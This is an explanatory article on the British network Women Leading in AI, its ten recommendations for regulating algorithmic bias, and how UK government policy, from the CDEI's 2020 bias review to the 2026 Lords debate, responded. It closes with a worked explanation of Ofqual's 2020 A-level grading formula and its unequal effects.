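# Women Leading in AI and its influence on UK AI policy debates

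## The network and its case for regulating AI first

Women Leading in AI is a British network of women in technology, politics, business and research who campaign for the state to regulate artificial intelligence. Ivana Bartoletti, Allison Gardner and Reema Patel founded it in 2018. A year later they published "10 Principles of Responsible AI", which makes ten recommendations for government action, including compulsory checks, audits and fines. The founders' chief concern was algorithmic bias, which occurs when a computer system produces systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. A recruitment program that ranks women below equally qualified men is biased in this sense, even if its makers did not intend it.

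A 2023 UK government white paper instead left AI to existing regulators, without a general AI law, and ministers then turned much of their attention to the most capable models. The network took a third position, starting from the harm that fairly ordinary software can do to ordinary people. It is hard to say whether its proposals changed any policy, partly because others had made many of them first.

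### The founders and their contacts

The three women met through the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to the Labour Party. Gardner told the story in a 2020 interview, Response-ability.tech's *Dr Allison Gardiner* (the title misspells her name). Patel worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI. Bartoletti was a privacy specialist who had earlier managed information governance for the NHS's counter-fraud service, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Ivana Bartoletti*. Gardner built machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past data and use them to make predictions. She recalled growing "a little mad" at policy people who talked about AI without understanding it.

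They began with a conference at the London School of Economics where only women spoke. Jersey Finance's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* dates it to 22 May 2018. Gardner, then a teaching fellow at Keele University and a local councillor, organised the day, and Bartoletti chaired it as head of the Fabian Women's Network. A fuller write-up, Digital Jersey's *Meet the female leaders and influencers of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists speakers from the Trades Union Congress, the industry body techUK, several universities and Parliament. It also cites Enron to show how little voluntary ethics can be worth. The American company, which overstated its earnings by hundreds of millions of dollars, had a fine code of ethics and ignored it.

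Gardner and Patel were both councillors, and Gardner credited their cross-party relationships with giving them access at Westminster. She named the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, whose MPs scrutinised the department then in charge of digital policy, and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers interested in the subject. She insisted that the network itself was not party political, though all three founders came from the same Labour-aligned society.

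Her account is a participant's memory, but the guest list at the report's launch bears it out. A consultancy whose staff attended described a packed room in Parliament, in Best Practice AI's *Women Leading in AI puts forth 10 principles for responsible AI*. Bartoletti and Patel spoke, along with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and techUK's Sue Daley. So did three people with official positions:

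- Jo Stevens, an MP, sat on the digital committee.
- Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, whose report he presented in a debate that Parallel Parliament (2018) reproduces. He also co-chaired the all-party group, as the record of one of its meetings in APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regulation* (2023) confirms.
- Roger Taylor chaired the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government's new advisory body, and appears under that title in Westminster eForum's *The UK’s artificial intelligence sector* (2019).

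They did not all want the same thing. Stevens thought big technology companies had run out of time to regulate themselves. Clement-Jones argued that regulation could create commercial opportunities. Daley, speaking for the industry, suggested building any regulator from an existing institution to avoid duplication. Taylor observed that the people most affected by decisions about what is fair do not have equal power to make them.

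The launch took place in 2019, but the surviving accounts don't give the day. Best Practice AI gives that year, as does a press article that survives as a repost on 7wData, *Women Leading In AI (WLinAI) Demand Tough Controls On Discriminatory Algorithms*. RegHorizon's speaker profile, *Ivana Bartoletti*, gives 2018, probably through confusion with the network's founding, which it dates to May 2018.

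It is unclear whether the network is still active, as the public record of its work under its own name ends in 2022. That year it launched AUDRi, a coalition for human rights in the digital world, with Bartoletti and the campaign group Equality Now, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ivana Bartoletti*. Bartoletti also spoke for the network at that year's Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on digital policy. Since then, the network has mostly been mentioned in its founders' biographies.

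The founders have had successful careers. Bartoletti went on to chair the Fabian Society and wrote a Council of Europe study of AI and equality with the lawyer Raphaële Xenidis (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023). She is global chief privacy and AI governance officer at the IT company Wipro (AI Magazine, *Top100 Women 2026*, 2026). Patel now leads a research firm, Elgon Social. Gardner worked for an NHS service that advised on AI regulation and then became Labour MP for Stoke-on-Trent South. By January 2025 she was co-chair of the all-party group that the network had once approached.

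### The ten recommendations

Four of the network's ten proposals, all reproduced by Best Practice AI, concern approval and oversight. The founders wanted the state to govern the deployment of AI as it governs medicines. They wanted an AI regulator to work alongside the CDEI and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The regulator would audit algorithms, investigate complaints from individuals, and issue notices and fines for breaches of data protection, equality and human rights law. It would also give guidance and make sure that organisations explained their algorithms fully to users and opened them to public scrutiny. The founders also proposed a "Certificate of Fairness", with a visible badge modelled on the kitemark, the British symbol of product quality. Each industry would set its own criteria, roughly as with food labels. Companies that earned the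 certificate would face reduced liability if something went wrong.

These four are in some tension. A medicines regulator sets the standard itself, whereas the certificate would leave much of that decision to the industries seeking it. Because the certificate would also reduce liability, an industry that set itself an easy test would gain legal protection for its members, and the people harmed by their systems would lose some of their remedy.

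Two recommendations put duties on organisations that use AI. Any organisation whose system significantly affects individuals would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents whom the system may affect and how it could harm them before it is used. Gardner helped to write P7003, a technical standard on bias for the engineers' association IEEE, and her description of it shows what such an assessment can involve. The developers ask whether the problem they have chosen is itself biased, where the data came from, which groups are missing from it, and whether the system will be used in a setting similar to the one where the data was collected. They then decide whether to deploy the system, and they do not deploy it if they cannot make it fair enough.

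The other duty would require public bodies that use AI for certain purposes to tell citizens that a machine made the decision, explain how it was reached, and say what would have to change for the person to get a different result. The last requirement is the most practical. A woman who has been refused a benefit may have little use for a description of the model, but she can act if she learns that one wrong income figure led to the refusal.

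The remaining four recommendations deal with work and skills. Companies would publish the effect of AI on their workforce and offer retraining to employees whose jobs they automate. Where they could not redeploy someone, they would pay into a digital skills fund. An audit would identify the skills the country needs, and a training programme would then supply them, with data ethics in the syllabus and a serious effort to bring young women and other underrepresented groups into technology. At the 2018 conference, the economist Catherine Colebrook had argued that automation was a particular concern for women because they hold many low-skilled jobs and are less likely than men to look for different ones, so fewer of them retrain. Bartoletti's *Intelligent futures*, written while she was Fabian chair, went further than the report by suggesting that employees might sit on their companies' AI ethics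 boards, which none of the ten recommendations proposed.

### What the comparison with medicines implies

Before a company may sell a new drug in the UK, it has to show the medicines regulator trial evidence that the drug is safe and works. After the drug goes on sale, doctors and patients report side effects. If the reports are bad enough, the regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence.

Applied to a program that screens job applications, this would require the vendor to measure its error rates for women and men, and for different ethnic groups, before selling it. Someone would have to keep measuring them once employers were using it, and a public authority could order it off the market. The biggest change would be in the burden of proof. Today, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination must first find out that software was involved and then gather evidence about a system she cannot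 inspect. Under a medicines-style regime, the vendor would need the evidence before she applied. Bartoletti was still pressing for this in the Internet Governance Forum's *A global framework to AI transparency* (2022), where she called for a fairer burden of proof and a global kitemark for audited systems. The A+ Alliance (2025), a coalition that campaigns on gender and algorithms, has since asked for much the same sequence of trials before release, independent audits, certification and continuing monitoring.

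The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a pill stays the same after approval, while developers constantly update software and customers put it to new uses. Gardner recognised that the same algorithm can produce very different outcomes in different settings. She cited an American hospital that had tried hard to build an unbiased system for deciding which patients got beds. The system still discriminated against Black and Asian patients, but the hospital was monitoring the results, noticed fairly quickly and corrected it. Her example supports the monitoring required by the medicines model, but gives little reason to trust approval before sale.

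The other difficulty is deciding what to measure. Drug trials usually have an agreed outcome, such as survival, but fairness has several possible measures, and they conflict. If two groups default on loans at different rates, for example, an imperfect risk score cannot be equally reliable in its warnings for both groups and also produce false alarms and missed cases at equal rates in each. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Taylor's remark at the launch about who holds the power to define fairness is therefore quite relevant to a certificate whose criteria industry would write.

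### The argument for rules

The founders' case begins with how bias gets into a system. Data record past decisions, including discriminatory ones, and a model trained on them learns to repeat the pattern. People also choose what data to collect. Bartoletti told a United Nations reporter in December 2024, in essence, that the way data is collected is not neutral (Samaan, 2024, *AI literacy is 'crucial' for individuals and more regulation is needed*). Gardner called the lack of diversity in the field "one of the fundamental reasons" for errors in machine learning, because a uniform team does not notice whom its product will fail. A study by the research group AI Now, reported in Vanian's *How to Fix Artificial Intelligence's Diversity Crisis* (2019), drew the same connection.

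The evidence about data is much stronger than the evidence about teams. Vanian cites the familiar case of facial recognition, which makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. The problem persists. Westminster Brief's *Women in Tech Taskforce* records a Commons exchange with the technology secretary Liz Kendall in which the Labour MP Johanna Baxter cited evidence that recruitment tools often favour male names almost five times more than female ones. On teams, Bartoletti reports that women make up 28 per cent of the AI workforce in Europe. That figure establishes that women are scarce, but not that hiring more of them would make the products fairer. The hospital in Gardner's story went wrong despite good intentions, and it, too, corrected the problem through measurement.

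Gardner asked her interviewer to imagine a Black woman whose heart attack a prediction program misses because it learned from patients with different symptoms. The woman should be able to seek redress, but she can't use the rights that data protection law already gives her if nobody tells her that an algorithm took part in the diagnosis, or that the doctor supposedly overseeing it deferred to it. I think most readers would grant that this is the best part of the founders' case, because it holds even if existing law is adequate as written.

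Gardner proposed an "info mark", a standard symbol that would have to appear wherever an algorithm had helped to make a decision affecting a person. Unlike the recommendation on public bodies, it would also cover private companies, but it would tell people less because no explanation would be attached. She also hoped for a political effect, with people seeing the symbol everywhere, realising how common these systems were and starting to ask questions. In 2026, so many services use AI somewhere that the mark would soon become as easy to ignore as a cookie notice, unless the law limited it to consequential decisions.

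She acknowledged that the alternative to new legislation was to sue under equality, human rights and data protection law, but said attempts to do so over facial recognition in Cardiff and London had failed. In August 2020, however, the Court of Appeal held in the Cardiff case that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check it for bias by race or sex. The ruling showed that existing law could be used to challenge such systems. But the claimant had seen the police van in the street, while someone whom a program marks down without telling them has no visible sign that it was used.

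Gardner argued in 2020 that regulation can inspire innovation, because developers have to be more inventive to build something good, and because diverse teams think of problems that nobody had tried to solve. She made the point again as an MP on 27 January 2025, in a debate on whether AI companies should be free to train their models on copyrighted work, saying "I reject the notion that regulation inhibits innovation" (text in Parallel Parliament, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026; date confirmed by Beyond the Vote, *Speeches by Gardner*). She told the House that for her doctorate she had built a small, high-quality dataset when a large one would have been easier, and her model worked better than expected. Britain's creative work, she argued, was likewise its "gold". If developers took it without paying, artists would produce less, and models would end up training on their own inferior output.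 Licensing and transparency would therefore benefit the AI industry as well as artists.

That claim is too strong. Some rules do stop some products, and the medicines regime exists partly to do so. Her doctorate shows that good data can beat plentiful data in one project, but not that a legal duty would improve a whole industry. She also cited a forecast that developers would exhaust the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032, but 2026 is almost over and the leading models have kept improving. These objections do not undermine the more modest claim that buyers will pay for systems they have grounds to trust, which is close to what Clement-Jones had said at the launch.

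Gardner was less optimistic about getting such rules through a legislature intact. She cited New York City as a warning. She thought a bill on automated systems there started out very good, but amendments reduced it to an advisory panel. When the panel asked for algorithms to examine, their owners claimed intellectual property rights, and a year later the panel had achieved nothing of value.

### Earlier sources of the same ideas

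Like New York's bill, the House of Lords report *AI in the UK* was a forerunner. It came out in April 2018, a month before the network's first conference. The committee behind it, chaired by Clement-Jones, had already taken up biased data and the need for diverse development teams. The committee wanted people to know when AI was making significant decisions about them, but it looked to industry to arrange this voluntarily and thought a general AI law inappropriate at that stage. The network took up several of the same concerns but called for compulsory measures.

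The origins of impact assessments are equally clear. In the same month, AI Now published a framework under which public agencies would assess their automated systems, disclose them, let outside researchers examine them and give people a way to challenge the results. Canada's federal government drafted a directive on automated decisions during 2018 and brought it into force in 2019. The directive requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using a system, with heavier duties where the likely effect on people is greater. A British official proposing such assessments in 2020 could have found the idea in any of these places.

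### What would count as influence

Because so many people were proposing similar things, it helps to sort the evidence for the network's influence into three grades.

The weakest form of influence is access to decision makers. The launch panel and Gardner's account of the digital committee and the all-party group are solid evidence of access. A select committee is a formal part of Parliament, while all-party groups, as an article in The Microbiologist notes, are not official committees, though their cross-party character can give them some leverage. A hearing with either body does not show what its members did afterwards.

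Official text that matches a recommendation is better evidence of influence. The strength of a match depends on its timing, how distinctive the shared wording is, and whether an earlier source fits just as well. For example, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that on 13 February 2019 the digital minister, Margot James, told Parliament that one of the CDEI's first two projects would study bias in decisions. The centre had chosen this subject at about the time the network was publishing its report, so its later work on bias cannot by itself count as a response. Slogans are weaker evidence still. Patel's *Fair and equal*, a Fabian essay written after Labour took office in 2024, quotes the science minister Patrick Vallance on the need to "regulate to innovate". The phrase sounds very like Gardner, but many other people use similar language.

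The strongest grade of evidence is official text that names the network as the source of a proposal or as a reason for a decision. Within this grade, a name in a list of witnesses is much weaker evidence than credit for a particular recommendation. Praise from the founders' own side falls outside all three grades. RegHorizon's profile of Bartoletti says that technology leaders and international institutions back many of the recommendations, but it names none of them. Gardner's statements in the Commons are on the official record as the views of one MP, and they are evidence about the network only where she, or someone answering her, links them to it.

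## The government's case for principles and existing regulators

When the network called for an AI regulator in 2019, the government had just set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to advise on AI, and had decided that the new body should not regulate. Ministers announced the CDEI in 2017, consulted on it the following summer and appointed its board in November 2018. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) gives it the jobs of spotting risks and gaps in the rules, describing good practice, and advising ministers on what to change. The CDEI could recommend a law, but it could not audit a company's software, investigate a complaint or fine anyone.

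Most respondents to the consultation agreed that the CDEI should work with regulators and not become one. The ICO (2018), the data protection regulator, welcomed the assurance that the CDEI would not regulate data or AI, though the ICO had an interest in protecting its own remit. Businesses thought the plan focused too much on ethics, while charities and academics doubted that a body so close to industry would challenge it. The CDEI was also not very independent of government. It was a committee of the digital department, staffed by civil servants, and its chair had to agree each year's work with the secretary of state. Ministers promised to give it a basis in law later.

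The regulator that the network wanted to put beside the CDEI would therefore have held the powers that ministers had deliberately left out.

### The 2020 review of bias

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's (CDEI) main work on the network's subject was its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which the chancellor had requested in the October 2018 Budget. The review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. The CDEI commissioned a literature review, issued an open call for evidence, interviewed companies in recruitment and finance, and paid for polling and for technical work on reducing bias.

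It found clear evidence that algorithms can discriminate. In 1988, the Commission for Racial Equality had found a British medical school using a program that was biased against women and people with non-European names. It was much harder to say whether software was worse than the people it replaced, and scrapping a biased program would not reduce discrimination if the managers who took over were equally biased. In one British study of ordinary recruitment, applicants from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60 per cent more applications than white applicants to get a positive reply.

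But the review found that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, had no guidance on how that law applied to recruitment algorithms, so vendors largely regulated themselves. Many used the American four-fifths rule, which treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If 50 in every 100 men pass, for example, at least 40 in every 100 women should. British law has no such rule, and a tool that satisfies it may still be unlawful in the UK.

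Most of the 17 recommendations were for guidance, expertise and coordination. The government would explain what the Equality Act requires of organisations that use algorithms, the equality commission would make sure it could investigate algorithmic discrimination, and regulators would develop tools such as audit standards and certification. The boldest proposal was to require public bodies to publish how they use algorithms in significant decisions.

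The CDEI's board rejected the network's central demand. It saw no need "at this stage" for a specialised regulator or a new act of Parliament, because most of the difficulties were specific to each sector and the algorithm was usually only one part of an already regulated decision. It accepted that new law might be necessary if the existing law failed.

The review attributed the call for an algorithms regulator to Lord Sales, a Supreme Court judge. Women Leading in AI does not appear in its more than 200 footnotes, which cite the House of Lords AI committee, the Canadian government's impact assessment and the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body. The network could still have answered the call for evidence, but the review does not credit it where their proposals on audits and certification overlap.

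One of the review's three independent advisers thought it too timid. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), the adviser blamed the terms of reference, which were framed around the word "bias". People mostly associate that word with individual prejudice. I find this persuasive, because an algorithm can reproduce an old inequality accurately, and a search for prejudice or statistical error may miss it.

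The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) never received its promised basis in law. In September 2021 ministers changed its role and its board, saying that responsible innovation needed "more active support" (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The board closed on 9 September 2023 (CDEI, 2021). By then the staff were mainly producing tools, guidance and standards (CDEI, *Championing responsible innovation*, 2023). The government later renamed the remaining organisation the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The network's plan had relied on the CDEI as one of the new regulator's two partners, but the CDEI was easy to reshape because it was an adviser with no powers and no statutory basis.

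### The 2023 white paper

Rishi Sunak's government set out its pro-innovation approach on 29 March 2023, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing regulators would apply five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** a system should work reliably, and those responsible should keep checking it for risks.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn that a system is in use and, to a degree that depends on the risk, how it reaches its results.
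- **Fairness:** it should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for the system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful result.

The principles were not law. Ministers expected to place a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them when Parliament had time, but only if the voluntary version proved inadequate. They refused to create an AI regulator because they thought it would confuse the existing regulators and probably conflict with them. They also created no new rights or routes to redress, which left the fifth principle with little force, since people who had no practical way to challenge a decision before the white paper still had none after it.

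The best argument for the approach is that AI has too many uses for one set of rules. A chatbot that answers questions for a clothes shop may resemble one that helps to diagnose patients, but only the second can cause a death. A health regulator understands the harm a missed diagnosis can do and the benefits patients lose when a hospital turns down a useful tool. Regulators had told ministers that risk assessments should count those lost benefits. A general AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and policing, or defer to the bodies that already understand them.

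Ministers also argued that rigid legal definitions date quickly. Later developments support this argument, since Parliament could hardly have anticipated today's AI agents in a law written in 2019. But the network wanted duties that apply to decisions about people, and these stay relevant much longer than definitions of technology. Whether a hiring system rejects more women than equally qualified men matters as much in 2026 as it did in 2019. The Equality Act 2010, for example, applies to machine learning without mentioning it.

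The argument about cost is weaker than it looks. Small firms do find compliance harder, and most digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. But the industry warning that ministers quoted was about incoherent demands from several regulators. Ministers gave the example of an imaginary insurer that sets prices by algorithm and has to work out how data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law all apply to one product. A single law might make compliance easier for that insurer. Companies had also complained that the lack of cross-sector rules was creating uncertainty.

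Large companies liked the approach too. Microsoft's Hugh Milward told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023), five weeks before the white paper, that he would regulate the use of AI rather than the AI itself. BT's Adrian Joseph, who sat on the government's AI Council, praised its sector-specific stance. Milward also compared Microsoft's products to Lego blocks that other firms use to build their own. Regulation at the point of use puts much of the burden on those other firms, so Microsoft had an interest in the position Milward took, though he may still be right.

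### Lord Holmes's bill

The white paper acknowledged that some risks fall between regulators and that some regulators lack AI expertise. To address this, it proposed central support functions inside government. Ministers kept both the principles and the central functions in their February 2024 consultation response, which SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024) summarises.

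Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a stronger approach in a private member's bill, which would have created a central AI authority with a duty to look for gaps in regulation. The bill also provided for statutory principles, responsible AI officers in companies, supervised trials of new products, and transparency about training data. Lord Clement-Jones, who had spoken at the network's launch, supported the bill in debate (Clement-Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*). He complained that ministers expected regulators to "join the dots" without new powers or a lead regulator, and agreed with another peer that the workplace had no effective regulator.

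The workplace is an awkward case for the government because hiring is the standard example of algorithmic bias. Equality and data protection law cover hiring, but the two bodies that enforce them must oversee the whole economy. Job applicants have no equivalent of the financial regulator, which knows the banking industry, licenses its firms and can punish them.

The bill did not become law. The authority it proposed would have been more like a coordinator than a regulator that handled complaints and issued fines, as the network wanted.

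### Labour's promise and the 2026 debate

Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. It repeated the promise in that month's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws. The promise was narrower than many later critics suggested. The rules would have covered a few developers and would not have applied to the software that employers use to sift job applications.

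No such law followed. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. The King's Speech in May contained no AI bill, but it included a Regulating for Growth Bill with powers to create "sandboxes", in which companies test new products under supervision and sometimes with exemptions from the usual rules. On 2 November, Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) noted that the long-promised AI bill had still not appeared, although new rules and delegated powers were changing what organisations had to do.

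Holmes raised the question again in the Lords on 4 June 2026, in a short debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. He said young people were missing out on job shortlists without knowing AI had rejected them, and would have little redress even if they knew. He wanted a law built on common principles. Lord Thomas agreed and preferred a single regulator. He said the legal profession was dealing with confidentiality, bias, transparency and automated decisions, the same issues everyone else faced.

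Another peer cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Patel had worked, in which 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Even support this high is poor evidence that such a regulator would work, and it doesn't imply hostility to the technology. In the CDEI's polling of October 2020, only 23 per cent of people who knew about algorithmic decisions objected in principle to a fair and accurate algorithm helping to make them.

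On the other side, one peer warned that red tape would favour established companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". A Conservative speaker thought no single regulator could cover business, health, education, defence and the media. Lord Harper, who had served in the government that wrote the white paper, also opposed a single regulator, but he wanted a short act requiring existing regulators to adopt the principles. This is roughly the duty his own government had put off. Harper's position seems to me the hardest for ministers to answer, because it keeps the sector expertise they value and adds only an obligation to use it.

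The minister replied that most systems should be regulated at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology and regulators understand their own markets. She pointed out that some laws, including data protection law, already apply across sectors. When a peer asked what happens in a domain with no competent regulator, she answered that consistency is not always the most important aim and that each market's regulator is well placed to apply its own duties. This is a reasonable defence of having several regulators, but it doesn't help people whose problems fall outside every regulator's remit.

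### What became of the recommendations

No British government has adopted approval on the medicines model for AI in general. The closest equivalent is in medicine itself, where the medicines regulator also oversees medical devices, including software, and published a roadmap in 2022 for applying its rules to AI. A program that reads scans may therefore have to satisfy a product regulator before a hospital uses it, a step not required for software that reads CVs. Rejected job applicants do have one advantage that tends to be obscured in the network's argument about the burden of proof. As the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation explained in its review, the Equality Act requires an employer to disprove discrimination if data on outcomes suggest it, but applicants have difficulty using this rule because the employer usually has the data.

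Women Leading in AI's proposal for an AI regulator received the clearest rejection, first from the CDEI's board and then from Conservative and Labour ministers. The UK's approach is closer to what techUK's Sue Daley suggested at the network's launch, which was to build on existing institutions. A new Information Commission has replaced the ICO as the data protection regulator, but it is not a general authority for AI.

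The idea of a fairness certificate gained some support but did not become policy. The CDEI recommended certification and audit standards, and the government promoted voluntary standards and other ways of checking systems, but neither created an official mark. The CDEI also described a better model than the network's, in which the American standards agency NIST runs many companies' facial recognition algorithms on the same set of images. When NIST extended these tests to racial bias in 2019, some of the least biased algorithms were also among the most accurate. A certificate based on such tests would be better evidence of fairness than one based on criteria the industry had written for itself.

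The network wanted to reduce liability for companies that held a fairness certificate, but ministers did not offer this. Sandboxes are slightly similar, because a company can gain some legal relief by accepting supervision, but it doesn't have to prove that its product is fair. One peer in the June debate feared that successful trials could lead ministers to disapply laws permanently. Under the new bill, a company might gain protection by showing only that its product works.

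The proposals on work and skills fared better when they involved public funding than when they involved compelling companies to act. Ministers had launched a £1 million fund for digital skills among underrepresented groups in 2018, before the network reported, and the CDEI urged them to continue such programmes. Ministers did not require companies to publish AI's effects on their workforce or to pay into a skills fund for people they could not redeploy.

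### What would settle the question

The network and the government disagree about whether a general law and regulator would protect people better than sector regulators do, and whether the extra protection would be worth any resulting loss of innovation. Both argue mostly from principle, although much of what they dispute is measurable.

Researchers could start by comparing sectors with strong and weak regulators. They could test whether lending tools treat groups more equally than hiring tools do, and whether wronged bank customers find out and obtain a remedy more often than wronged job applicants. If bank customers and job applicants fared about equally, the case for a new regulator would weaken considerably. The answer shouldn't be assumed, because the CDEI found that finance had clearer regulation but recruitment was better at collecting the data on sex, race and disability needed to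 detect discrimination.

Measuring the harm to innovation requires separate evidence on what compliance costs firms of different sizes, how long it delays products, and how many useful products never reach the market. The European Union's AI Act, which applies common rules across sectors, offers a comparison, but Britain and the EU differ in too many other ways for differences in growth or investment to prove much. Comparing small firms that sell the same product in both places would be more informative.

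In 2023 the government promised to monitor whether its framework was working and to use the results in deciding whether to legislate. In the June 2026 debate, a peer asked what assessment ministers had made of the policy's effectiveness and whether they had compared its costs and benefits, but the minister's reply included neither an assessment nor a comparison.

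## The A-level grading algorithm and the rules on automated decisions

In August 2020, a few months before the CDEI published its review of bias, England's exams regulator used a formula to grade pupils whose A-level exams the government had cancelled. A-levels are the qualifications that most English 18-year-olds use to get into university. The results caused so much anger that ministers abandoned them after four days. The affair has become the standard British example of an algorithm harming ordinary people, so it is a natural test of the network's case for checking such systems before anyone uses them.

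Roger Taylor chaired the regulator, Ofqual, at the time. He also chaired the CDEI, the role Policy Connect (2020) listed when advertising a talk by him that February, and he had spoken at the network's launch. Ofqual had not wanted to calculate grades. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Taylor recalled advising ministers in March that socially distanced exams were the best option. The education secretary cancelled the exams anyway and directed Ofqual to standardise teachers' assessments without letting grades rise too far above the previous year's.

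### How Ofqual calculated a grade

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject. The grades were generous, with 13.9 per cent of entries given an A*, compared with 7.7 per cent in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their pupils would perform on a good day, but some pupils do worse than that every year. Research also suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. So for larger classes Ofqual used the rankings and ignored the grades.

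It then worked out how many of each grade a school should get. The method, set out in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), comes down to one formula, applied to each grade in each subject at each school:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- **P** is the share of this year's class that should get the grade or better.
- **c** is the share of the school's pupils who got it or better in the subject over the past three years.
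- **p** is the share of those past pupils who would have got it if they had followed the national pattern for people with their results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16.
- **q** is the same estimate for this year's class.
- **r** is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE records Ofqual could find, in the past classes or the present one, whichever is lower.

The calculation therefore starts from the school's history. If this year's class did better at GCSE than earlier classes, q is larger than p and the school gets more high grades. If Ofqual has few GCSE records, r is small and the grades depend almost entirely on the school's history.

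An invented sociology class of 20 shows how the calculation worked. Over the previous three years, the school entered 60 pupils, of whom six (10 per cent) got an A and none got an A*. Based on the national pattern, 12 per cent of those earlier pupils would have got an A or better, compared with 17 per cent of this year's stronger class. Ofqual has GCSE records for 80 per cent of the class and a larger share of the earlier pupils. The share of the class who should get an A or better is 10 + 0.8 × (17 − 12), or 14 per cent. That is 2.8 pupils, which rounds to three.

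The teacher has submitted one A* and four As. The three highest-ranked pupils get As, so the best pupil loses her A*, and the fourth and fifth drop to a B. If the national pattern gives an A* to 2 per cent of past pupils and 3 per cent of present ones, the formula produces an A* share of 0.8 per cent, which is less than a fifth of a pupil.

The fourth pupil would have got a B even if she had written only A-grade essays for two years. Her work affected only her place in the ranking, and her GCSE results affected only the estimate for the whole class. She could have got the A by overtaking the third pupil, who would then have lost it.

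One more step could still change the result. Ofqual spread the pupils along a national scale on which an A began at 500 marks, then moved the boundaries to bring national results close to those predicted. The third pupil in the sociology class would have about 511 marks. If the boundary for an A rose to 515, she too would get a B, because of results at other schools.

### The exception for small classes

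Ofqual could not sensibly apply percentages to a class of three, so it gave small classes more of their teachers' grades. It measured size with an average that combines this year's entry with the total for the past years and stays low if either number is low:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ this year's entry + 0.5 ÷ past entries)

Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes that scored below 5, the formula alone for those above 15, and a blend of the two for those in between. The sociology class scores 30, so its teacher's grades have no effect. A class of six at a school with 18 past entries scores 9, which gives the teacher's grades 60 per cent of the weight. A class of two with eight past entries scores 3.2, so all its teacher's grades stand.

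Because teachers were generous, this gave the smallest classes a considerable advantage. In Latin, 72 per cent of schools were in the smallest category, and the share of A grades or better finished 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, only 9 per cent of schools were in that category, and the share finished 0.4 points above. Ofqual had expected something like this. It could have offset the generosity by marking larger classes down further, but decided that this would be unfair to them.

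### The results and the withdrawal

Ofqual lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or about 280,000, and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the reductions were by one grade. Overall results still improved on 2019, with the share of A grades or better rising by 2.4 points. Ofqual compared the types of school and college as follows:

| Type of school or college | A or better, 2019 (%) | A or better, 2020 (%) | Change (points) |
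|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

The 4.7-point rise in top grades at private schools became the best-known figure of the affair, but it is slightly misleading because private schools started from a much higher level. Proportionally, their top grades rose by about 11 per cent, compared with 10 per cent at comprehensives and only about 1.5 per cent at the colleges. Colleges tend to be big, with classes too large to qualify for the small-class exception.

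Taylor admitted that Ofqual had known small classes would favour private schools and had found no solution. But he maintained that standardisation still gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades would have done. Four days after results day, the government announced that pupils would get their teachers' grades, which, if Taylor was right, made the inequality worse. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), pupils ended up with the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one. This raised the share of grades at A or above to at least 37.7 per cent, from 25.2 per cent the year before.

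### What the network's proposals would have done

The network's proposal most relevant to this case is a right to an explanation, which would include what had to change for the result to be different. A truthful explanation to the fourth pupil in the sociology class would be that she needed a classmate to do worse, or pupils in earlier years to have done better. An official who had to write that in June might well have seen the problem, but a letter in August would have come too late to save her university place.

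An algorithmic impact assessment is a less certain remedy, because Ofqual already did much of what such an assessment involves. It tested its model on past results, compared it with alternatives and analysed the effects on demographic and socio-economic groups. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Taylor also said Ofqual had identified a risk to bright pupils at historically weak schools, affecting about 0.2 per cent of grades. It could not tell in advance which grades were wrong, so it relied on appeals to correct them.

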